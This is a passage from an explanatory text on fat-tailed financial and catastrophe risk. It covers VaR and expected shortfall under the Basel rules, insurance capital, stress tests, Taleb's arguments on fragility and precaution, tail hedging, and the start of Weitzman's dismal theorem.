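Researchers dispute whether this pattern is a law. Xavier Gabaix and his colleagues derived the exponent from the size of trades. If trading volume has a tail exponent of 1.5 and a trade moves the price in proportion to the square root of its volume, then a price change larger than x requires a volume larger than a multiple of x², and the probability of such a volume falls as x to the power −3. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) cites Farmer and Lillo's reply that the effect of volume on price differs between markets and even between shares, so it cannot produce a universal exponent. It also cites estimates of the exponent from 2.5 to 4, depending on the share. But a risk manager does not need a universal law, since every exponent in that range is above 2 and implies much fatter tails than a bell curve.

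With a tail exponent α of 3, returns have finite variance, but estimates of that variance converge slowly because squared returns have a tail exponent of only 1.5.

The consequences for extreme falls are much larger. Suppose a share index falls by more than three standard deviations on one day a year. With an exponent of 3, it falls by more than six standard deviations about once in 8 years, and by more than twelve about once in 64 years. Under a normal distribution, the six-deviation fall would happen about once in four million years. A bank that relied on the normal distribution would hold almost no capital against a loss that its traders should expect several times in their careers.

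### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio will not exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. If the one-day 99% VaR is €1 million, the loss should exceed €1 million on one trading day in a hundred. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average of the losses worse than a stated quantile. The one-day 97.5% ES is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days.

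An example is a €1 million share portfolio whose daily return has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, or €10,000. Under a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations. The ES is the height of the standard normal curve at the chosen quantile divided by the probability beyond it. At 97.5%, this is 0.0584/0.025, or 2.34 standard deviations. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has power-law tails with an exponent of 3, is a common choice for modelling fat tails. The figures below scale it to the same standard deviation.

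| One-day measure | Normal | Fat-tailed, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% VaR | €19,600 | €18,400 |
| 99% VaR | €23,300 | €26,200 |
| 97.5% ES | €23,400 | €29,100 |
| 99.9% VaR | €30,900 | €59,000 |
| 99.9% ES | €33,700 | €89,000 |

At 97.5%, the fat-tailed portfolio has the lower VaR. Compared with a normal distribution of the same standard deviation, a fat-tailed one has more quiet days and more extreme days, but fewer moderately bad ones. An analyst who checked a normal model only at this level would conclude it was slightly too cautious. At 99.9%, where losses should exceed VaR about once in four years, the same model understates VaR by almost half.

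The ratio of expected shortfall (ES) to value at risk (VaR) depends on the tail of the loss distribution. Far into a power-law tail with exponent α, ES is α/(α − 1) times VaR. That is 1.5 times for shares, whose exponent is about 3, and about 2.4 times for an exponent of 1.7. Under a normal distribution, the ratio falls towards 1 further into the tail, so VaR is close to the average loss beyond it.

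### Why the Basel rules changed measure

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and supervisors, sets standards that its members write into their own law. From 1996 it let banks with approved models base their capital for trading losses on a 99% VaR. After banks' trading losses in 2007–08 far exceeded that capital, the committee began the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which replaced the 99% VaR with a 97.5% ES.

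Under a normal distribution the two measures are almost equal, at €23,300 and €23,400 in the example, even though the new level looks less strict. A bank with thin-tailed positions would therefore see little change, but the new measure is 11% higher for the fat-tailed portfolio.

VaR also doesn't measure how large the losses beyond its threshold are. Suppose a bank lends €1 million to a borrower who has a 0.9% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. The 99% VaR is zero, because the chance of default is below 1%. If the bank instead lends €500,000 to each of two such borrowers, who default independently, the chance of at least one default is 1.8%. The VaR rises to €500,000, even though spreading the money has made the loans safer. The 99% ES correctly falls from €900,000 to about €504,000. A trader with a VaR limit can exploit this flaw in VaR by selling insurance against events just rare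 enough to lie beyond the threshold.

The committee also required banks to calculate ES from a year of severe market stress, so that a few calm years do not shrink their capital requirement. Banks must now assume that hard-to-sell positions take longer to exit, up to 120 days for the least liquid. They then multiply the result by at least 1.5 to allow for some error in the model.

### Checking the estimates against outcomes

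Supervisors can check a bank's VaR by counting the days on which losses exceed it. In 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 99% VaR two or three times, and the Basel rules raise the bank's capital requirement from the fifth time onwards. But the test is weak. If losses actually exceed the bank's figure on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the bank still has about a 44% chance of four or fewer such days in a year.

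ES is harder to check than VaR. A year contains only about six days with losses beyond the 97.5% threshold, and with fat tails one of those losses can dominate their average. ES is also not elicitable, and more data would not change that. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if there is a penalty for wrong forecasts that is lowest, on average, for a forecaster who reports the true value. For the 99% VaR, that penalty is 99 cents for each euro by which the loss exceeds the forecast and one cent for each euro by which it falls short. Supervisors can use it to rank competing VaR models.

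The statistician Tilmann Gneiting pointed out in 2011 that ES has no such penalty. A simple example using the 50% ES, the average of the worst half of cases, shows why. Position A always loses €2. Position B loses €4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Both have an ES of €2. If a coin toss decides which position the bank holds, the worst half of cases consists of losses of €4 with probability 1/8 and €2 with probability 3/8, which gives an ES of €2.50. But if a forecast of €2 has the lowest average penalty for both A and B, it must also have the lowest for the coin toss, whose average penalty is the mean of the other two. The penalty would therefore favour a forecast of €2 over the correct €2.50.

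This makes ES harder to compare across models, but it can still be tested. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that a penalty can score forecasts of VaR and ES when the two are reported together. The Basel rules set capital by ES but use a simpler check on the model, counting how often losses exceed VaR at 97.5% and 99%. A model can pass both counts and still underestimate the largest losses.

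### The rules at the end of 2026

Ten years after the committee first published the new standard, the EU, the UK and the US had yet to bring it fully into force. The EU has applied the rest of the Basel III package since January 2025, but the Council of the EU records two postponements of the market-risk rules, to January 2026 and then to January 2027, because other jurisdictions were making no progress. The law did not allow a third postponement, so in June 2026 the European Commission adopted a different kind of relief, described in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. The rules start on 1 January 2027, but unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, a multiplier will for three years offset the extra capital that some banks would otherwise have to hold. The permanent version was still undecided in December, when Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely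 to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported that dealers wanted more credit for diversification across asset classes.

According to HM Treasury, the UK's Basel 3.1 rules start on 1 January 2027, except those for internal models of market risk, which start a year later. Banks keep their existing model permissions in the meantime, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026). The Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, was still consulting on adjustments to the model rules in June 2026.

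The US was the last to act. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), issued with two other agencies in March, would replace VaR with a measure based on ES that "better accounts for tail risk". Banks would use a standard formula by default. Supervisors would approve internal models one trading desk at a time, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reported on 1 December that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote that month.

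A better measure does not necessarily mean higher capital requirements. A staff memo cited in ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) estimates that the US proposals would together lower the required core capital of the largest banks by 4.8%, though that figure covers loans and other risks as well as trading. The estimate still shows that choosing a tail measure and deciding how much capital to require are separate decisions, and the second is largely political. The reasons for delay in Europe were also mainly about competition with foreign banks.

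### Insurers and the 1-in-200-year loss

Solvency II, the EU's regime for insurers since 2016, requires enough capital to withstand all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes over the next year. This is a 99.5% VaR over one year, or a 1-in-200-year loss. The requirement covers risks such as falling share prices and policyholders living longer than expected, as well as storms. An insurer that holds exactly this amount every year has about a 5% chance that its losses will exceed its capital at least once in a decade.

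No insurer has two centuries of relevant claims, so companies simulate thousands of years of storms and earthquakes and apply them to a map of the properties they insure. Climate scientists use similar weather simulations, but insurers also estimate the damage from the simulated wind speeds.

An insurer then has to combine its risks. Under the standard formula, a company that needs €100 million against market losses and €100 million against property and liability claims does not hold €200 million, because both are unlikely to go wrong at once. The formula assumes a correlation of 0.25 and requires

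√(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100) = €158 million.

This method is exact for normal distributions. With fat tails, its result can be too low if a major disaster also causes markets to fall, and ordinary years provide little evidence about whether one would.

Switzerland uses a 99% ES for insurers instead of a 99.5% VaR. The Swiss figure is about 3% higher for a normal distribution, but 20% higher for the fat-tailed distribution above. The EU has kept VaR for insurers but dropped it for banks' trading.

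### Stress tests and caps on losses

Other tools do not require calculating the probability of a disaster. In a stress test, a supervisor describes a bad scenario and calculates whether each bank would still have enough capital after it. The Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2025, for example, had unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by a third. A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure and works back to the events that could cause it, which may reveal a dependence that nobody had modelled.

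Choosing a scenario still requires judging what is plausible, and banks have a strong interest in that choice. The Federal Reserve voted 6–1 in September to seek comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Public comment can expose mistakes in the models, but it can also help banks arrange their portfolios to suit the test. Averaging makes capital requirements steadier, but it also makes them lag behind the risk. If a bank's stress losses rise from 3% to 5% of its assets, its requirement is based on the average of 4%.

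Position limits cap exposure. Under the Basel rules, a bank's exposure to a single borrower or group of connected borrowers may generally not exceed 25% of its core capital, so one default cannot wipe out the bank, however likely that default is. Such a limit works less well for a short seller, who borrows a share, sells it and must buy it back later. The share price has no upper limit, so capping the initial size of the position does not cap the loss.

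Insurers often cap losses by contract. In a typical reinsurance treaty, the insurer bears the first €100 million of a year's storm losses, and a reinsurer pays the next €200 million. The insurer also bears any losses above €300 million. Suppose the probability that a year's losses exceed x is (€10 million/x)^α for x of at least €10 million. The reinsurer's average yearly payment is then the area under this survival function between €100 million and €300 million.

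| Tail exponent α | Average total loss | Average reinsurance payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | €110 million | €8.3 million |
| 1.0 | infinite | €11.0 million |
| 0.9 | infinite | €14.6 million |

The average total loss is infinite in the last two rows, so no premium could cover it, but the reinsurer can price its capped share in all three. That price depends on the exponent, but an error in the exponent changes it only by a moderate factor. The cap limits what the reinsurer can lose but leaves the insurer exposed to losses above €300 million. For those losses, the insurer has to buy more cover, limit what its policies pay, or accept the chance of failure. If it limits its policies, households or the state bear the rest of the loss.

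A catastrophe bond transfers disaster losses, up to a fixed limit, from an insurer or government to investors. The insurer or government sets up a separate company that sells the bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. Investors receive the return on those assets plus a premium. If a specified disaster occurs before the bond matures, usually within about three years, some or all of the money goes to the insurer or government instead of being returned to investors. Investors cannot lose more than they paid, and because the money is already set aside, the payout does not depend on a reinsurer staying solvent after the disaster.

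Many of these bonds pay according to a physical measurement, such as a hurricane's air pressure, which is quick to verify but may not match the damage. Jamaica had a $150 million bond of this kind. Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in July 2024, but the storm's air pressure did not fall low enough to trigger a payment. Hurricane Melissa met the conditions in October 2025, and Jamaica received the full amount, though it covered only a small part of the storm's cost.

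### Risk that the models help to create

In markets, people act on estimates of risk and their actions move prices, whereas a flood estimate has no effect on rainfall. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has argued since the early 2000s that this feedback undermines risk models when they matter most. He and Hyun Song Shin called the result endogenous risk, meaning risk that arises from the behaviour of people within the system. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the sway, and because they all did so together, the sway grew.

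Suppose a bank limits its one-day 99% VaR to €1 million and uses a normal model. If daily share returns have a standard deviation of 1%, it can hold €43 million in shares. If the standard deviation doubles, it can hold only €21.5 million and has to sell the rest. One bank's sales have little effect on prices, but if many banks have similar limits and models, they all sell at once. Prices then fall further, measured volatility rises again and the limits force more sales. In calm periods, low measured risk lets every bank build up larger positions. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management faced such a wave of selling in 1998.

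A distribution that fits the tails better does not answer this objection if the data come from a period when few firms had to sell at the same time. It may even do harm if supervisors persuade all banks to adopt the same improved model. Danielsson therefore favours a variety of models and institutions, so that some investors are free to buy when others must sell.

Regulators have accepted part of this argument. They require banks to calculate ES from a period of stress, so capital requirements don't fall as far in calm markets. Basel III added a countercyclical buffer, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, which authorities can raise during a credit boom and release in a downturn so that banks don't have to sell assets or stop lending. A minimum ratio of capital to total exposure, which isn't adjusted for estimated risk, limits how much a bank can borrow even when its models estimate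 that risk is low.

Other parts of the reform may make banks more alike. The standard formula protects against a bank whose own model is too optimistic, but banks that use it share its errors and the incentives it creates. Bautzer (2026) reported in October, in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, that temporary relief in Europe had done little to encourage the use of internal models. It is unclear whether a shared formula is more dangerous than separate but similar models, since banks' own models also rely on much the same data.

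The Bank of England has tried to observe the feedback directly. In an exercise it completed in 2024, it gave about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds the same market shock and asked each how it would react. It then told them the combined effect of their answers and asked again. Some funds had counted on borrowing more than the banks were willing to lend them in such conditions, a mismatch that no firm could have found by examining its own portfolio.

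## Taleb's case for limiting exposure instead of forecasting

Banks and insurers usually estimate an extreme loss first and then decide how much of it to bear. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, would start with the exposure. He argues that even when people cannot estimate how likely a large shock is, they can often tell how badly it would hurt them and act to limit the harm. His book *The Black Swan* (2007) made this argument famous. A Black Swan is an event of great impact that the people exposed to it did not foresee. The name refers to Europeans' belief, before they reached Australia, that all swans were white. Whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer. In *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) argues that the banking collapse of that year was not a Black Swan to anyone who had looked closely at how banks measured risk.

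### What an average can support

The argument begins with the slow convergence of averages under fat tails. Taleb's yardstick is the reliability of an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. These are his figures for how many observations of a one-sided fat-tailed quantity would match it:

| Tail exponent α | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| 1.75 | 79 |
| 1.5 | 737 |
| 1.375 | 8,632 |
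| 1.25 | 1.9 million |
| 1.125 | 1.9 × 10^14 |

The last row of the table has about the same exponent as the 80/20 land distribution. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) rounds its figure to 10^14, while the running text of Taleb's book gives 10^11 for the same case. The number also depends heavily on how error is measured. At this exponent, about 4.4 million observations would reduce the error of a single draw by the same factor as 30 normal observations do. The table's figure is much larger because it also has to offset the wider scatter of single draws from the fat-tailed distribution. We could not collect even 4.4 million observations of wars or financial crises.

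Taleb and colleagues propose a conservative rule of thumb that treats any quantity with α at or below 2.5 as unforecastable in practice. That covers cotton prices (1.7) and most of the power laws that Newman found in nature, but not share returns (about 3) or the Louisiana rainfall (about 6.6). The rule is about averages. Taleb accepts that one can estimate fairly well how often a quantity will exceed a given size, but he considers this nearly useless to anyone whose loss depends on how far the quantity exceeds that size. He makes the same complaint about Tetlock's forecasting tournaments.

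The same problem can arise without a power law. In Taleb and colleagues' lognormal example, 85% of observations fall below the mean, and half of all observations fall below 13% of the mean. A forecaster who knew the true mean and always forecast it would look too pessimistic 85% of the time.

### What a quiet record can hide

Nobody observes a probability distribution. People observe events, and many distributions could have produced the same events while implying very different extremes.

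Suppose a bank earns €1 million in 98% of years and loses €100 million in the other 2%. On average it loses about €1 million a year, but it has a 67% chance of going twenty years without a loss. Its accounts would then show a steady profit and no risk. Banks that did suffer the loss may have closed and dropped out of the data, which would make the surviving records look even better. According to Taleb, the largest US banks lost more money in 1982 than they had made in their entire history.

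People who have assumed thin tails can dismiss the evidence against them as bad luck. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two partners called the market's move a ten-standard-deviation event. Taleb uses Bayes' theorem to argue that a wrong model is a far more likely explanation than bad luck. Such a move has a probability of about one in 10^23 under a normal distribution, but one in 203 under a fat-tailed distribution of the same scale with α = 2. Someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal distribution should therefore, after the move, give that distribution a probability of about 2 in 10^15.

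For his 2008 paper, Taleb examined 43 series of market prices, including currencies, metals, share indices and interest rates. He measured their kurtosis, a common gauge of fat tails that depends on the fourth power of each price change. In 10,000 daily observations from a normal distribution, the largest should contribute about 0.6% of the total. For the S&P 500 index of US shares, one day in 56 years contributed 79%, and for silver, one day in 46 years contributed 94%. An estimate that depends so heavily on one day could change completely with the next extreme day. A series that was generally volatile one year tended to be volatile the next, but the total of its extreme moves, those beyond 7%, did not predict the next year's total.

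The large moves had no typical size either. Rises of more than 5 times the average daily move averaged 6.5 times it, rises of more than 10 times averaged 13.9, and rises of more than 20 times averaged 35.9, though there were only six of those. Under a normal distribution, moves beyond a high threshold barely exceed it. Taleb therefore distrusts stress tests that assume a standard "crisis". He notes that the investment bank Morgan Stanley predicted a credit crisis and still suffered severe losses because it misjudged how deep the crisis would be.

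Extreme value theory addresses this problem, and Taleb has become more favourable to it. In 2008 he wrote that it worked better on computers than in the real world, because its results depend on an exponent, α, that nobody can measure well enough. In more than 40,000 estimates of α from economic data, he found an average error above 1, and even a smaller error could multiply the expected loss beyond a threshold by more than ten. By 2020, Taleb and colleagues were calling methods for measuring the tail "quite potent" and citing the Dutch, who use extreme value theory to design their dikes, as an example to follow. They point out that errors in estimating α are thin-tailed, so the estimate settles much faster than an average does as data accumulate.

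These positions are partly compatible. A rough estimate that puts α near 1 is enough to show that past averages are a bad guide. But whoever chooses the height of a dike needs a specific number from the fitted curve, with all the uncertainty that Taleb complained of in 2008.

### Fragility and the fourth quadrant

Since nobody can change how market crashes are distributed, Taleb focuses on the payoff, meaning what each outcome does to the person exposed to it. He sorts decisions by whether the quantity involved has fat tails and whether the payoff depends on the size of that quantity or only on whether something happens.

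| | Payoff depends only on whether it happens | Payoff depends on its size |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Forecasts are very safe | Forecasts are mostly safe |
| Fat tails | Forecasts are safe | The fourth quadrant: forecasts are dangerous |

A bet on whether a market will crash this year belongs in the lower left cell, because the gambler can lose only the stake, however deep the crash. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares is in the fourth quadrant, where Taleb trusts no model. He advises moving left by changing the payoff. A reinsurer that caps its share of storm losses does this, so it can set a price even if the average total loss is infinite.

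A correct forecast does not protect an investor from a payoff that allows ruinous losses. Taleb describes a firm that bet in 2017 that markets would be calmer than other investors expected, and went bust even though it was right. He illustrates the problem with a contract that pays 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's price move in standard deviations. Five days with moves of 1 and two days with none produce a total gain of 2. Six days with no move and one with a move of 5 produce a loss of 18. The average daily move is 0.71 in both weeks, so correctly predicting that average would not tell a forecaster which result to expect.

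Taleb calls something fragile if harm grows faster than the shock that causes it. A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. He argues that anything breakable that has lasted must be fragile in this sense, because small shocks vastly outnumber large ones. If every tremor damaged a coffee cup in proportion to its strength, the millions of small earthquakes each year would soon wear the cup away.

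Uncertainty raises the average loss of anything fragile. Suppose a factory loses €1 million if its sales fall by 10%, €2 million if they fall by 15% and €4 million if they fall by 20%. A certain fall of 15% costs €2 million. If falls of 10% and 20% are equally likely, the average fall is still 15%, but the average loss is €2.5 million. The owner can see from these three cases that losses accelerate as sales fall, without knowing how likely each case is, and can reduce that acceleration by, for example, borrowing less.

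Judging how vulnerable something is to extreme events is often easier than estimating their probability, but it still requires knowing how that thing will respond to shocks larger than any it has undergone. Engineers can find this out for a beam by loading it until it breaks, but nobody can run that test on an ecosystem or the world economy.

### Ruin and repeated risks

Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, so survival requires avoiding it at every exposure. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin each year, the probability of surviving is about 90% over a century, about 37% over 1,000 years and below 1% over 5,000 years. Because each year's risk looks acceptable on its own, Taleb judges a risk by how much it would shorten life expectancy if people kept taking it. At 1 in 1,000 a year, expected survival is 1,000 years, and adding a second independent risk of the same size cuts it to about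 500.

Ruin is eventually certain unless the risk falls fast enough. If the risk began at 1 in 1,000 a year and fell steadily, halving every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 87%. The argument for limiting exposure is therefore strongest for risks that people plan to take indefinitely, and weaker for a dangerous period that they can expect to end.

An average over many people is also misleading for one person who takes the same risk repeatedly. If a hundred people spend a day at a casino and the 28th loses everything, the 29th can still play, and the casino can work out its profit by averaging over all of them. If one person goes for a hundred days and loses everything on day 28, that person cannot play on the remaining days. A process is ergodic when the average over time for one player equals the average over many players at once, and gambling with a risk of ruin is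 not ergodic.

The two averages can differ even if nobody goes bankrupt. Taleb draws on the work of the physicist Ole Peters with Murray Gell-Mann. Peters uses a coin toss in which a player's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is 131 times the original stake because a few players make enormous fortunes, while the typical player has about 0.5% of the stake left. A player who risked only a quarter of their wealth each time would typically gain 0.6% a round. That fraction comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run.

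Peters and Taleb say this corrects a basic mistake in economics. Many economists reply that their theory never told people to maximise average wealth. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the value of money to a person grows with the logarithm of their wealth, and someone with such preferences would stake the same quarter of their wealth on Peters's coin. Both sides would turn down the full bet, but they disagree about who deserves the credit and how to explain people's choices.

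### When precaution should override everything else

People who avoided every small risk of death could not drive or cross a road. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Taleb and four co-authors, tries to define when avoidance should take priority. Its principle applies when an action has a suspected risk of severe harm to the public and there is no scientific near-certainty that it is safe. The action's proponents then have to show that it is safe, and its opponents do not have to prove harm. This version of the precautionary principle, one of many, covers few cases but is very strict in those.

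The harm must be irreversible and also systemic, meaning it could spread through a whole society or the biosphere. Taleb and his co-authors leave local harm to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even when it is large. A pedestrian's misjudgment of traffic is local because it does not cause other people to make the same mistake, while one infection can lead to thousands more.

A model in the 2020 paper by Taleb and colleagues shows why spreading matters so much. Let an outbreak grow from one case to X = e^(rt) cases after time t, and let the growth rate r be uncertain, with an exponential distribution: P(r > s) = e^(−λs). Then

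P(X > x) = P(r > ln(x)/t) = x^(−λ/t).

The growth rate r has a thin tail, but the number of cases follows a power law with α = λ/t. If λ is 2 and t is in weeks, α is 2 after one week, 1 after two weeks and 0.5 after four. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour. Still, the model supports acting early, when containment takes few resources and the data are poor, instead of waiting for a better estimate of r.

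Taleb also treats uncertainty about a model as a reason for more caution. People who distrust climate models, for example, have to allow for both more and less warming than the models predict, and only more warming could be ruinous. The 2014 paper concludes that scepticism about climate models should lead to stricter policies.

Taleb and his co-authors justify this strictness by treating ruin as an infinite harm, because it lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected harm, which outweighs every finite benefit. But if adopting a technology and rejecting it both carry some tiny chance of ruin, both have an infinite expected harm, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. They reply that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This answers the fear that scratching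 one's nose could set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, but it doesn't help in choosing between two new technologies, since neither has a long record. Anyone making that choice has to forecast which is more likely to cause ruin.

### Modified crops and nuclear power

The 2014 paper applies the precautionary principle mainly to genetically modified crops and nuclear energy. It calls for severe limits on the crops but mostly leaves nuclear energy to cost-benefit analysis, because scientists have studied the dangers of radiation and meltdowns extensively and the damage from a small number of reactors would be far from global. The principle would apply to nuclear power only on a large enough scale, but it applies to modified crops at any scale, because they can breed with wild plants and nobody could then recall the new genes. Farmers also grow modified crops so widely that a hidden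 defect could reach much of the food supply at once. In 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90% of US corn and 94% of US soybeans.

Most biologists who study genetically engineered crops reject the verdict. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that food from these crops was less safe than food from conventional ones. Taleb and his co-authors had already compared such evidence to surviving a round of Russian roulette. They are right that twenty years without a disaster cannot rule out a very rare one. But the same is true of every other recent change to farming, so they also need a reason to single out genetic engineering.

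Taleb and his co-authors treat genetically modified crops differently because traditional breeders changed plants slowly and locally, so harmful varieties died out before they could spread. An engineer who puts a fish gene into a tomato skips that test. This distinguishes modified crops from those of ancient farmers, but much less clearly from those of modern breeders. Since the first half of the twentieth century, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to mutate seeds at random, and farmers have planted thousands of the resulting varieties. Conventional varieties can also cover whole regions within a few years. The 2014 paper concedes that growing one crop over vast areas is a worry in itself, which suggests that the precautionary principle should apply to how widely and quickly farmers adopt any new variety.

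Critics also ask how a crop could cause global ruin. Taleb and his co-authors think this is the wrong question, because one can establish that harm could spread without knowing what the harm would be. Some geneticists doubt that outsiders can judge the risk, and they reply that an expert on roulette doesn't need to be a carpenter. But the odds at roulette can be calculated from the number of slots on the wheel, whereas predicting whether a gene will spread in the wild requires knowing whether it helps the plants that carry it. A gene for resisting a weedkiller, for example, gives a wild plant little advantage where nobody sprays. The verdict on a crop depends entirely on whether its risk is classified as systemic, and nobody can decide that until biologists have answered such questions.

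Rejecting the crops also does harm. Golden rice contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, which many poor children lack. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in approving it. Taleb and his co-authors compare such arguments to urging the poor to play Russian roulette for money. They would rather add vitamins to food and stop turning US corn into fuel, which they say uses enough grain to feed two thirds of a billion people. Those policies may be better, but they don't help children in countries that have adopted neither.

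Both opponents and supporters of nuclear power object to the verdict on it. Opponents doubt that the harm is local, because fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe in 1986 and some nuclear waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Supporters argue that limiting reactors may lead countries to burn more coal and gas, whose emissions affect the whole planet. Taleb and his co-authors would use direct analysis to determine how much nuclear power is safe, but they offer no figure.

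### Redundancy, caps and the barbell

When a danger is systemic, the 2014 paper recommends removing its source or putting up barriers to stop it from spreading. It advises against adding clever countermeasures, since these can have dangerous side effects.

For firms and investors, Taleb recommends redundancy, meaning spare capacity that looks wasteful in normal times. People have two kidneys although they can live with one. He reports that Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its usual volume of transactions on one day in August 2007, and asks whether 29 times would have broken the clearing system that settles trades. A company can build in redundancy by holding cash it does not need. Idle cash has a cost, but it lets its owner buy cheaply after a crash. Debt raises profits in good years but makes ruin possible in a bad one.

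Capping losses is the most direct way out of the fourth quadrant, but the cap has to apply to the combined loss as well as to each individual one. Taleb warns that an insurer with a limit on every claim may still owe an enormous total if thousands of claims arrive together. He also criticises annual bonuses, because a trader who takes a risk that goes wrong once in twenty years can collect many of them before the loss occurs and does not have to give them back.

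Taleb's barbell strategy puts most of a portfolio into very safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and a small part into very risky ones. An investor with 90% in safe assets and 10% in risky ones can lose at most 10% if the safe assets keep their value, and could gain a great deal. A portfolio made up entirely of moderately risky assets might have the same variance and lose far more. But even the safe assets can lose value, because inflation can erode government debt and some governments default.

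### What tail hedging costs and earns

Tail hedging means paying regularly for protection that pays out in a crash. The usual instrument is a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when they fall far below that price. Taleb has a financial interest in tail hedging through his affiliation with Universa Investments, a fund manager that specialises in it. In his 2008 paper, he mentions insurance as a way to limit losses but thinks it is better to change what one owns.

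Defenders of tail hedging say it can raise long-run growth even if the hedge loses money on average. Suppose shares gain 10% in nine years out of ten and lose 50% in the tenth, and a hedge pays 30% of the portfolio's value in the crash year and nothing otherwise. The hedge's fair price is then 3% a year.

| Portfolio | Good year | Crash year | Growth per year over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | +10% | −50% | 1.7% |
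| 80% shares, 20% cash earning nothing | +8% | −40% | 1.8% |
| Shares and a hedge costing 4% a year | +6% | −24% | 2.5% |
| Shares and a hedge costing 5% a year | +5% | −25% | 1.5% |

At 4%, the hedge costs a third more than its fair price and still beats both alternatives, because avoiding a deep loss leaves more money to grow afterwards. At 5%, the investor would do better holding some cash, or even doing nothing.

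The dispute is mostly about price. Researchers at AQR, an investment firm that sells competing strategies, have argued that investors who regularly bought put options on share indices paid far too much, and that holding fewer shares would usually have protected them more cheaply. Universa replies that simple option-buying programmes are a poor guide to what a skilled manager can do. It reported a return of more than 3,600% for March 2020, when the pandemic hit markets, but that was on the small sum its clients had spent on hedging, and their portfolios as a whole gained far less from it. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had dropped its tail hedges shortly before, partly because of their cost, and press reports put the payout it missed at more than $1 billion.

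One crash cannot show whether the hedges were worth their price over the long run. Nearly all of a tail hedge's gains come from a handful of extreme months, so by Taleb's own reasoning its average return is very hard to estimate. AQR's claim that hedging loses money and Universa's claim that it makes money are therefore equally difficult to prove.

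## Catastrophe in cost-benefit analysis: Weitzman, Nordhaus and the dismal theorem

Investors can look up the price of a tail hedge, but nobody sells insurance against catastrophic climate change, so economists have to calculate what protection would be worth. They use integrated assessment models, which combine a simple model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. The best known is DICE, built by the Yale economist William Nordhaus.

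Before 2009, economists argued mostly about the discount rate, which converts future losses into today's money. At 1.4% a year, the rate in the British government's Stern Review of 2006, €1 million of damage in 200 years counts as €62,000 today. At 5.5%, close to the rate Nordhaus used, it counts as €22. Martin Weitzman of Harvard thought that the worst possible outcomes could matter more than the choice of rate. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved that, under certain assumptions, the value of protecting the future against catastrophe has no upper limit. He called this result the dismal theorem.

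### The theorem step by step

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption, meaning all the goods and services people use, is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting climate damage. People have constant relative risk aversion, so they dislike a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption equally whether they are rich or poor. Their utility, or well-being, is

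U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η),

where η (eta) measures how strongly they dislike risk. An extra unit of consumption is then worth C^(−η). With η = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, it is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have a hundredth. As C approaches zero, this value grows without limit.

Weitzman then asks how much consumption society would give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. This amount is the average of βC^(−η) over all possible futures, where β is the discount factor.

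If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the price is

β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2).

With η = 2, β = 1 and μ = 0, the price is exp(2s²), which equals 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and 66 million when s is 3. It is finite for every s.

In reality nobody knows s, so people have to infer it from a limited number of observations, which in Weitzman's model stand for the findings of scientific and economic studies. They also need a prior, or starting probability distribution, for s. Weitzman chooses one that does not depend on the units of measurement, so it falls as a power of s. Updating it with the observations makes large values of s unlikely but never rules them out, and their probability still falls only as a power of s.

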